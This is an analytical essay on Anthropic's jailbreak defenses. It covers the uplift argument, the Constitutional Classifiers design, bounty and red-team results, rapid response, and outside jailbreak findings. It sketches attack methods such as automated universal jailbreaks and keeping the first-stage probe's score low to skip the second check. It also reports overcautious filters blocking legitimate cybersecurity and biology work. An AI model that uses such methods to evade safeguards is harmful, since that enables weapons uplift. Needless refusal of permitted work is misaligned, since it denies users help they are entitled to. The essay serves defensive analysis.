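# Anthropic's case for defending AI models against jailbreaks, and the objections to it

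## Why Anthropic tries to stop universal jailbreaks

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes Claude, a family of large language models, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, including requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards and make it give help that its developer wants it to refuse. So Anthropic adds a second layer of protection made of classifiers, which are models that score text as harmful or harmless and can block it.

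The danger is uplift, meaning how much more harm a person could cause with the model than with other available means. Even an alarming fact gives no uplift if it can be found in any library, but months of troubleshooting help might give a beginner a great deal.

Some people try to get this kind of help. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Both accounts are based on what Anthropic caught, so they can't show how many attempts it missed or how far anyone would have got.

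Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team in early 2025, just after releasing its first paper on these classifiers. Mrinank Sharma led the team, which had nine other members. Its areas of work were jailbreak resistance, automated red teaming, in which software makes authorized attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses, and monitoring. The monitoring was meant to catch both misuse by people and misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The team works alongside a larger Safeguards organization that builds the deployment infrastructure and maintains the rules for users.

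Sharma no longer leads it. NDTV reported that Sharma announced a resignation on February 9, 2026, and The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the 'world is in peril'* said that Sharma planned to move back to the UK and write poetry. Anthropic does not appear to have named a successor publicly. The work has continued. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which founding member Erik Jones co-authored, introduced a monitoring technique in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it responds.

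### What a novice would need

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain why they concentrate on universal jailbreaks, out of the many kinds that users find. They worry most about a non-expert whom an AI model might raise to something like expert ability. They argue that this person needs three things from the model to get significant uplift.

The answers have to be reliable, because a novice usually can't check a scientific claim and will build on a bad answer that an expert would often spot. The model also has to help with the vast majority of the novice's questions, since a complex scientific process has many steps and help with only a few leaves the novice stuck on the rest. And the answers have to be detailed, specific and correct, because general knowledge isn't enough to carry out a technical procedure.

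A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that reliably gets a model to give detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. In effect, it turns a guarded model into an unguarded one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that preventing universal jailbreaks would significantly reduce real-world CBRN risk "once these risks become substantial". Writing in early 2025, they left open whether the risks had reached that point.

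This argument establishes that a universal jailbreak is enough for uplift, but stopping universal jailbreaks removes most of the uplift only if novices have few other ways to get the same help. A collection of narrow jailbreaks, each good for a handful of questions, could in principle cover a whole project. Sharma and colleagues accounted for that possibility by pooling each red teamer's results across all of that person's attempts. Still, collecting narrow jailbreaks is slow, and a novice with several half-working methods has no good way to tell which answers to trust. A trained biologist is much better able to check answers and fill in missing detail, so the case for stopping universal jailbreaks gets weaker as the attacker's skill rises.

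### What the safeguards let through on purpose

Anthropic first put the argument into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The levels come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework that ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but couldn't rule it out and wanted practice with the protections before it needed them. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic now treats several Claude models as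 able to give such help with known chemical and biological weapons.

The ASL-3 protections are not designed to stop Claude from giving out single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, although they often do. Anthropic based this choice on consultations with biosecurity experts from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, who described weapons processes that demand a lot of knowledge and skill, fail often and tend to have one or more bottleneck steps. Most of the ways an AI model could add to the risk therefore involve repeated questions over long projects, where a single leaked fact makes little difference.

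Anthropic also tolerates some jailbreaks. Getting past the safeguards often makes the model's answers vaguer, less complete, or wrong. A jailbreak that greatly reduces the model's capabilities is unlikely to help a novice, who needs reliable and detailed answers. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the measures do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

This is a sensible way to spend limited effort, and it follows from the three conditions. But it depends heavily on a judgment about how much damage is enough. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that a jailbreak might still count as highly effective if the loss of capability is minor, and that it is often unclear whether the loss is minor. The classifiers also looked only for biological weapons at launch, so protection against chemical, radiological and nuclear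 weapons depended on refusal training and the older safeguards.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Sharma and colleagues offer a toy model of how much it helps to make an attacker work for each answer separately. In it, a project has N steps, all of which must succeed. Each step has a 95% chance of success if the attacker gets an answer as detailed as an unguarded model would give, a 50% chance with half the detail, and a 5% chance with less than that.

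With an unguarded model, the attacker gets full detail at every step, so the whole project succeeds with probability 0.95^N. For the guarded model, Sharma and colleagues use the result of their most successful red teaming participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of ten test questions. They therefore assume a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half detail. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the project succeeds with probability 0.77^N.

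On a single step, the classifiers only lower the attacker's success rate from 95% to 77%, but the gap compounds. At 50 steps, the unguarded attacker succeeds 7.7% of the time and the guarded attacker about twice in a million, a ratio of roughly 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold from simulated runs. The median is larger because a few lucky attackers, who get full detail at unusually many steps, pull the average success rate above the typical attacker's.

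Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, and a novice who gets a wrong answer can sometimes recover by asking again. But they think the 60/40 split overstates the attacker's success, because it comes from the best of more than a hundred people, who also got feedback on which answers had worked. The 5% case also never comes up for the guarded model, because the attacker always gets at least half the detail.

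The assumption that matters most is that the attacker gets only one try at each step. People who fail at a laboratory procedure usually try again. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, allows three tries at each step. It keeps the paper's other numbers and assumes that the attacker has the same level of detail on every try. A step with full detail then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05³ = 0.999875, and a step with half detail with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Over 50 steps, the unguarded attacker succeeds 99.4% of the time, and the guarded attacker succeeds with probability (0.6 × 0.999875 + 0.4 × 0.875)^50, or about 7.7%. The unguarded attacker is therefore about 13 times as likely to succeed as the guarded one, compared with 36,000 times as likely when each step allows only one try.

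| Steps | Unguarded, one try | Guarded, one try | Ratio, one try | Ratio, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 67 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000 | 13 |

With three tries per step, the guarded attacker does about as well as the unguarded attacker did with one. But 13 isn't necessarily the right ratio, because extra tries only help if the attacker notices that a step has failed, and a novice may not. Failed attempts also use up time and materials, and they risk injury or discovery. On the other hand, an attacker who keeps asking might turn some partial answers into full ones, which would lower the ratio further. The model gives no usable estimate of the size of the effect, because changing one reasonable assumption changes the answer by a factor of almost three thousand.

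With a universal jailbreak, the attacker gets full detail at every step, exactly as with an unguarded model, so the ratio is 1 whatever numbers we choose, including the number of steps and tries. All of the protection in this calculation comes from forcing the attacker to find a separate jailbreak for each answer, which is a good reason to care about universal jailbreaks in particular.

The model also compares Claude with safeguards only to Claude without them, so a 36,000-fold drop in success with Claude doesn't mean risk falls by the same factor. Uplift is the help Claude gives beyond everything else an attacker could use, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a developer's filters.

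### The three-part plan and the case that it suffices

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. It plans to make them hard to find, detect the ones people do find, and repair the defenses quickly.

For the first job, Anthropic relies mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations in real time and are trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. For detection, Anthropic runs slower, stronger classifiers over past traffic and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials. It also runs a bug bounty that offers $1,500 to $26,000 to anyone who reports a universal CBRN jailbreak. If a skilled red teamer needs about 50 hours to find a good one, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. In the repair stage, called rapid response, Anthropic detects new jailbreaks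 after release and quickly retrains the defenses to block them and their variants. Anthropic expected this to take one to ten days in many cases, and weeks to months for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness.

The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company saw no way to turn this into a number, because nobody has solid statistics on how AI affects the risk of CBRN attacks. It settled on a qualitative reading, which was to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that stricter readings exist, such as one that demands protection against every path. The milder reading isn't unreasonable, since a demand for perfect safeguards would rule out releasing anything, but readers should know that Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and then judged that it had passed.

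The argument itself goes through seven ways in which an attacker might get sustained help. Anthropic considers one of them by far the most important, a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. Before classifiers, such jailbreaks were common and easy to use for most AI models. The other routes all looked unlikely to the company:

- An attacker could find a private universal jailbreak, but would have to do so well before bounty hunters and everyone else who looks for jailbreaks.
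- An attacker could buy one on the black market, if the seller kept it from everybody who might report it.
- Some vetted customers have exemptions from the classifiers for legitimate work, and an attacker could pose as such a customer or steal one's credentials.
- Thieves could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for their own use.
- Thieves could also pass the stolen weights around, so that someone else used them without safeguards.
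- An attacker could ask only innocent-looking questions and piece the answers together. Anthropic replies that it designed the classifiers to catch this.

Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It reasoned that they are hard to find, that the bounty uncovers them, and that they can be fixed quickly, but it gave no calculation.

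If the forecast is right, a sixty-day project could include six to twelve days on which a novice could find a working jailbreak through a web search. How much the interruptions would matter depends on how the novice uses the model. Anthropic assumes dozens of queries spread over weeks or months, as problems come up, and interruptions would badly hurt a project like that. But a person can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, and someone who used one day of access to draw up a complete plan would lose little when the jailbreak stopped working. Anthropic raised this scenario itself and wrote that it could not be confident about how likely it is. It left such short interactions out of its main analysis because it reasoned that anyone with weeks to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. That seems plausible for a process that keeps going wrong, but Anthropic's case depends on this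 assumption more than any other, and the public version of the report has no data on it.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy now requires

When Anthropic made this case, its Responsible Scaling Policy promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, no longer makes that promise unconditionally. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all AI developers, and that a careful developer who pauses alone may let careless ones set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry.

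GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, counts defenses against jailbreaks among the commitments that Anthropic will keep whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. It recommends a higher standard for the industry, under which each company would make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

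The firm part of this commitment is to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, a minimum set in 2025. Anthropic would still meet that part if its models became far more useful to a weapons maker while the classifiers protecting them became no more robust.

The policy also covers a harder case, AI systems that could substitute for the rare experts who can design *new* chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises protections for these systems that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider range of uses. But the attackers in this scenario are well-funded teams with recent PhDs who can check the answers themselves, so the argument based on what a novice needs is much weaker against them.

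Two new kinds of document are meant to hold Anthropic to its plans. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks in the chemical and biological classifiers that worked at least as well as all the bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal with an automated system on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards Anthropic previously described. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to ask for an outside review of these reports.

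The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a large gap in these defenses. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, hired and vetted by outside vendors, had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched these with another Claude model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. So there is little sign that anyone exploited the gap, though Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have been hired.

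In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that a period with its output classifiers down would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, only worse, and that it expected such events to be rare. This outage began that same month and lasted eleven months. It affected contractors, not the public, which limits the damage. But a single internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the logging could not reveal that the blocking had failed.

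## How the classifiers and rapid response work, and how they did in tests

Anthropic calls the written rules behind its classifiers a constitution. The chemical weapons version lists forbidden content, such as acquiring, purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals, and allowed content, such as common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

### From written rules to a filter

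To turn the rules into training data, Sharma and colleagues use a language model that was not trained to refuse. It writes questions in every category and gives them harmful or harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Software then augments the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize the same content in many forms. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, the team adds harmless queries written by contractors so that the classifiers don't block too much.

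With this method, Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating fresh data, without collecting examples by hand. But the harmful examples are only a model's approximations of dangerous conversations, so the classifiers still need to be tested against people.

In the first design, an input classifier scores the user's whole prompt. An output classifier scores the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time as the model writes it, because users watch the answer appear and Anthropic can't take back what they have already read.

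The output classifier has to judge unfinished answers, so at each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. In training, every token adds a penalty for the gap between the estimate and the correct label for the full answer. At first the estimate is σ(z_t), where z_t is the raw score at token t and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Over the first three quarters of training, the team gradually replaces this with the highest value so far, the maximum of σ(z_τ) over all τ ≤ t. The highest value matters in use because a single crossing ends the answer. Using it from the start can make training unstable, since the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

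### The first tests

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. It invited 405 people to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN questions, and 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the test, with a central estimate of 4,720.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, although nine reports had more than six such answers. Many of the best scores came from gaming the automatic grader, so those answers were probably less useful than their scores suggested. One report seemed to be a complete success because a software fault let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues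 didn't count it against the classifiers. That is fair as a measure of the classifiers, but an attacker could still have used the fault to get answers.

The bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking jailbreaks is much easier for a filter that refuses that much, so we can learn little from this result about a filter that a company could actually use.

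An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, had a much longer list of harmless content, recalibrated thresholds and smaller classifiers. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which worked 86% of the time on Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 conversations and too few to distinguish from chance. That often-quoted figure applies only to the chemical weapons version. With rules covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also rose more on chemistry questions than on other questions.

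Unlike machine-generated prompts, people change tactics when they fail. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demo to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

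The demo was easier to beat than a real deployment in two ways. An automatic grader told participants right away whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in real use it would have tried to find and block the successful methods. Even so, the demo showed that universal jailbreaks against these classifiers exist. Anthropic's later tests mostly measure how much effort it takes to find them.

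### The 2026 redesign

Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei, Sharma and colleagues published a redesign, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. When questions and answers are judged separately, the classifier that checks only the answer will miss one that looks harmless alone but is dangerous in light of the question. The redesign fixes this with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then scores the answer, as the model writes it, together with everything before it.

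The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the old pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer. To reduce this, the team added a first classifier that needs less computing power, which screens all traffic and passes on about 10% of it. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they lead to a second check, not a refusal.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which needs even less computation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights and adds up the results, giving a probability of harm σ(W·ψ_t + b), where ψ_t stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for a constant. Because the guarded model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In one worked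 example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A probe this simple easily raises false alarms, and two changes to its training are meant to prevent them. The first averages the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't flag a whole answer. The second gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous later, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate on that paragraph, because half of its examples are labeled "harmful". With the new weighting, the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless and give high scores only to the dangerous part.

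When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination did better than either one alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, apparently because the two make different mistakes. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so more than 99% of the escalated traffic passed the second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. But the stronger classifier only checks exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attacker who can keep the probe's score low avoids the second check entirely.

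### What the red-teaming counts can prove

Sharma and colleagues compare four systems by having paid testers try to get each one to answer eight CBRN questions. They count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the answers it gets to more than five of the questions score at least half as high as an unguarded model's, and as a universal jailbreak only if this holds for all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Traffic refused |
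|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, which Anthropic calls production-grade. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. It had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems, at 0.005 per thousand queries, and Sharma and colleagues call it the most robust.

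The reduction in compute is beyond doubt, but the ranking of the systems by robustness is uncertain. If the last system were as easy to break as the third, we would expect 5 × 198/569 = 1.74 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, the chance of finding one or none would then be e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74), or about 48%. The result would therefore be unsurprising even if the probe had added no robustness. Even at the first system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%.

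A better comparison pools the three newer systems, which together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first. If all four were equally robust, a split at least this favorable to the newer ones would happen about 4% of the time. That's decent evidence that judging answers in context helps, but it's weaker than the 4% suggests. The calculation assumes that every query is an independent try, when one skilled tester can account for several vulnerabilities and thousands of queries.

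Conditions also changed between the rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The higher reward and the samples should have made those systems easier to break, which counts in their favor, but the new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The third system's result of zero covers only the bounty. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

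The phrase "no universal jailbreak" also needs care, because under the original definition a jailbreak is universal if it gets answers to the vast majority of questions. The attack on the last system got answers to at least six of the eight questions, which is close to that threshold.

Most of Anthropic's headline 87% drop in refusals can't be due to the new design. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. In the table, Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first design has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the new rate is about a third lower than that. The two middle systems refused less than the final one. All of these rates are low, so the difference hardly matters to most users.

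### What the tests leave out

Testers in these programs worked in a chat setting and knew in advance which questions they had to get answered. Sharma and colleagues named both as limitations in 2025. Many people now use Claude as an agent that runs code, searches the web and works through long tasks with little supervision. Dangerous help from an agent could span many files and actions, and the chat tests don't measure how well the classifiers catch it.

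The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. In the prototype test, only four reports contained a successful jailbreak for the hardest question, while more than thirty did for the easiest. A real weapons project would have its own mix of questions, and nobody outside such a project knows how hard they would be. A model grades each answer by how many points it shares with an unguarded model's answer, which doesn't show whether a novice could carry out the instructions.

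The testers are a small and unusual group who pass a screening and have no use for the answers. In the prototype test, they also got paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to push further. Someone who wanted a weapon might try for longer, but would have no grader to show which answers were good.

### Learning from one example

Anthropic uses rapid response to handle the attacks that get through. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues start with a single jailbreak that has worked. A language model summarizes the jailbreak's strategy and writes up to a thousand variants aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrain the input filter on these variants, mixing in harmless queries so that it doesn't start refusing everything.

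They tried this on six types of attack against three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. After seeing one example of each type, the best method cut the success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same types, and more than 15-fold on altered versions. Refusals of harmless queries barely rose. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining on the original examples alone, but only about 1.3% of the time with the full set of variants.

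The study used old models and old attacks, so it is best read as evidence that the idea can work. The researchers also wrote the altered versions of the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would see that the old method had stopped working and look for what the new filter missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system adapts may be able to exploit it.

They also set out three conditions for rapid response to make sense. The developer has to detect a new jailbreak before malicious people use it much, and then repair the filter quickly. No single answer can be catastrophic, because a repair does nothing about an answer that someone already has. The study simply assumed that a later review can detect every harmful answer. The last condition is easier to meet if, as Anthropic assumes, a novice needs help over many weeks.

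Anthropic faced a real case in the summer of 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of what was then its strongest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated June 9. A jailbreak then prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic therefore had a repair in place within 22 days of launch. That fits its forecast for repair times, but the forecast ranged from a day to months, so most repair times would have fit it. The 99% applies to the technique that Anthropic already knew about, and protection against altered versions was much weaker in the 2024 study.

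### The classifiers on Anthropic's current models

By 2026 the classifiers covered much more than weapons. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that those on Fable 5 flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

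Anthropic has dealt with this by blocking more than it needs to. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities, and that its classifiers would still block some harmless and borderline requests. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than those on Opus 5, another current model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but that doesn't rule out less severe ones. Outsiders sometimes disagree with the company about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

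The wide margin hampers ordinary work. Anthropic sells vetted organizations the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's reading of Anthropic's own figures, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Biologists had a similar problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both good and bad purposes. If Anthropic was right that it could safely drop so many blocks, most of the original ones had been stopping legitimate work.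 An average refusal rate of 0.05% can hide this problem, because the refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to block.

The arrangement continues with the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. In his commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the two are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. A universal jailbreak for Fable in either field would therefore give the public roughly what Anthropic now reserves for organizations it has vetted.

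## Whether determined attackers make the defenses pointless

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to protect AI models from deliberate trickery, and most of their defenses have failed. The work began with image classifiers. In 2014 researchers showed that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many others then proposed defenses. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, report that later tests broke most of these defenses, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out.

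Many defenses looked strong only because they were tested with the usual attacks, which didn't fit them. A few changes to the attacks were enough to break most of these defenses. Real attackers adapt this way all the time, studying a defense and changing tactics to beat it, so a defense that has only faced fixed attacks hasn't been tested much.

Most published defenses for language models have been broken. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past all 12 defenses they tested, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

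Weak tests are also harder to spot with language models. A failed attack doesn't prove that a defense works, because the attack may have been poor. With image models, researchers could check for this by letting the attacker change the picture without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so if it failed, something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often failed even when the model had no defense. When they wrote, in early 2025, people were still better than software at jailbreaking.

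Anthropic avoided the most common mistake by paying skilled people to attack its classifiers and letting them change tactics as they went. It also has advantages over the image researchers, who usually assumed the attacker had full access to the defense. Someone attacking Claude sees only whether it answers, and Anthropic can ban the attacker's account or retrain the classifiers. But Schwinn and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because a defense that depends on it becomes vulnerable once the secret gets out. Outsiders also can't repeat Anthropic's tests unless the company lets them.

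### Raising the price of an attack

Anthropic replies that it aims to make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", not impossible, and to have other layers of defense behind the classifiers (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In the 2026 paper on the redesigned classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that no defense is perfectly robust and that attackers typically find new ways around defenses that used to work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible.

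Most security works this way. A lock that takes an expert all day to pick still keeps out nearly everyone. Even a temporary delay can be useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders see a dangerous capability coming and when malicious people can use it in practice. Governments and others can use that period to prepare.

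The reply is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any bad result. If someone breaks the classifiers after a week of work, Anthropic can say that a week is a lot of effort. To judge the defenses, we need to know how much effort an attack takes, how useful the jailbroken model is afterward, and whether anyone notices.

### How many hours experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has spent years trying to break the leading companies' safeguards. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding them was getting harder. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and use an already public attack on one system. Breaking another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests covered biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost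 anything else.

Xander Davies (2025), who works on the institute's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. He thinks this difference explains why public evidence seems to conflict. A company can truthfully report strong defenses against biological misuse on the same day that people post screenshots of the model saying something toxic.

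Smarter models don't seem to be much harder to break. In data from a public red-teaming competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies and the institute both credit the improvement to companies' investment in defenses, which is encouraging for Anthropic because it means the work is effective. But Davies said that attackers got more sophisticated every time defenders made progress, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents.

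Seven hours is still only one working day. Anthropic's paid testers reported an average of 27 hours for each of the four universal jailbreaks they found in its older design, and 100 hours for the only one they found in the next design. Outside experts with automated tools also broke the version after that, which had survived the bounty program. These are hours of skilled work, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. But the extra hours would hardly matter to a funded group that could hire a specialist for a month.

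Automation also changes the cost of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports the first fully automated attack to produce a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, but that excludes months of research and development. The institute withheld some of the details, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. So the attack was well beyond a novice in early 2026. But an attacker has to do the development work only once and can then run the attack again cheaply.

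Results on more recent models are mixed, and most concern cybersecurity. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that the institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch.

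Claude Fable 5 did better. The institute, the US government and several private groups spent thousands of hours testing it before its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. There was still none by June 30. This is good evidence that a company can make universal jailbreaks much harder to find than they were in 2025, although it relies on Anthropic's own account of what the testers found. The defenses also included a filter that blocked a lot of harmless work.

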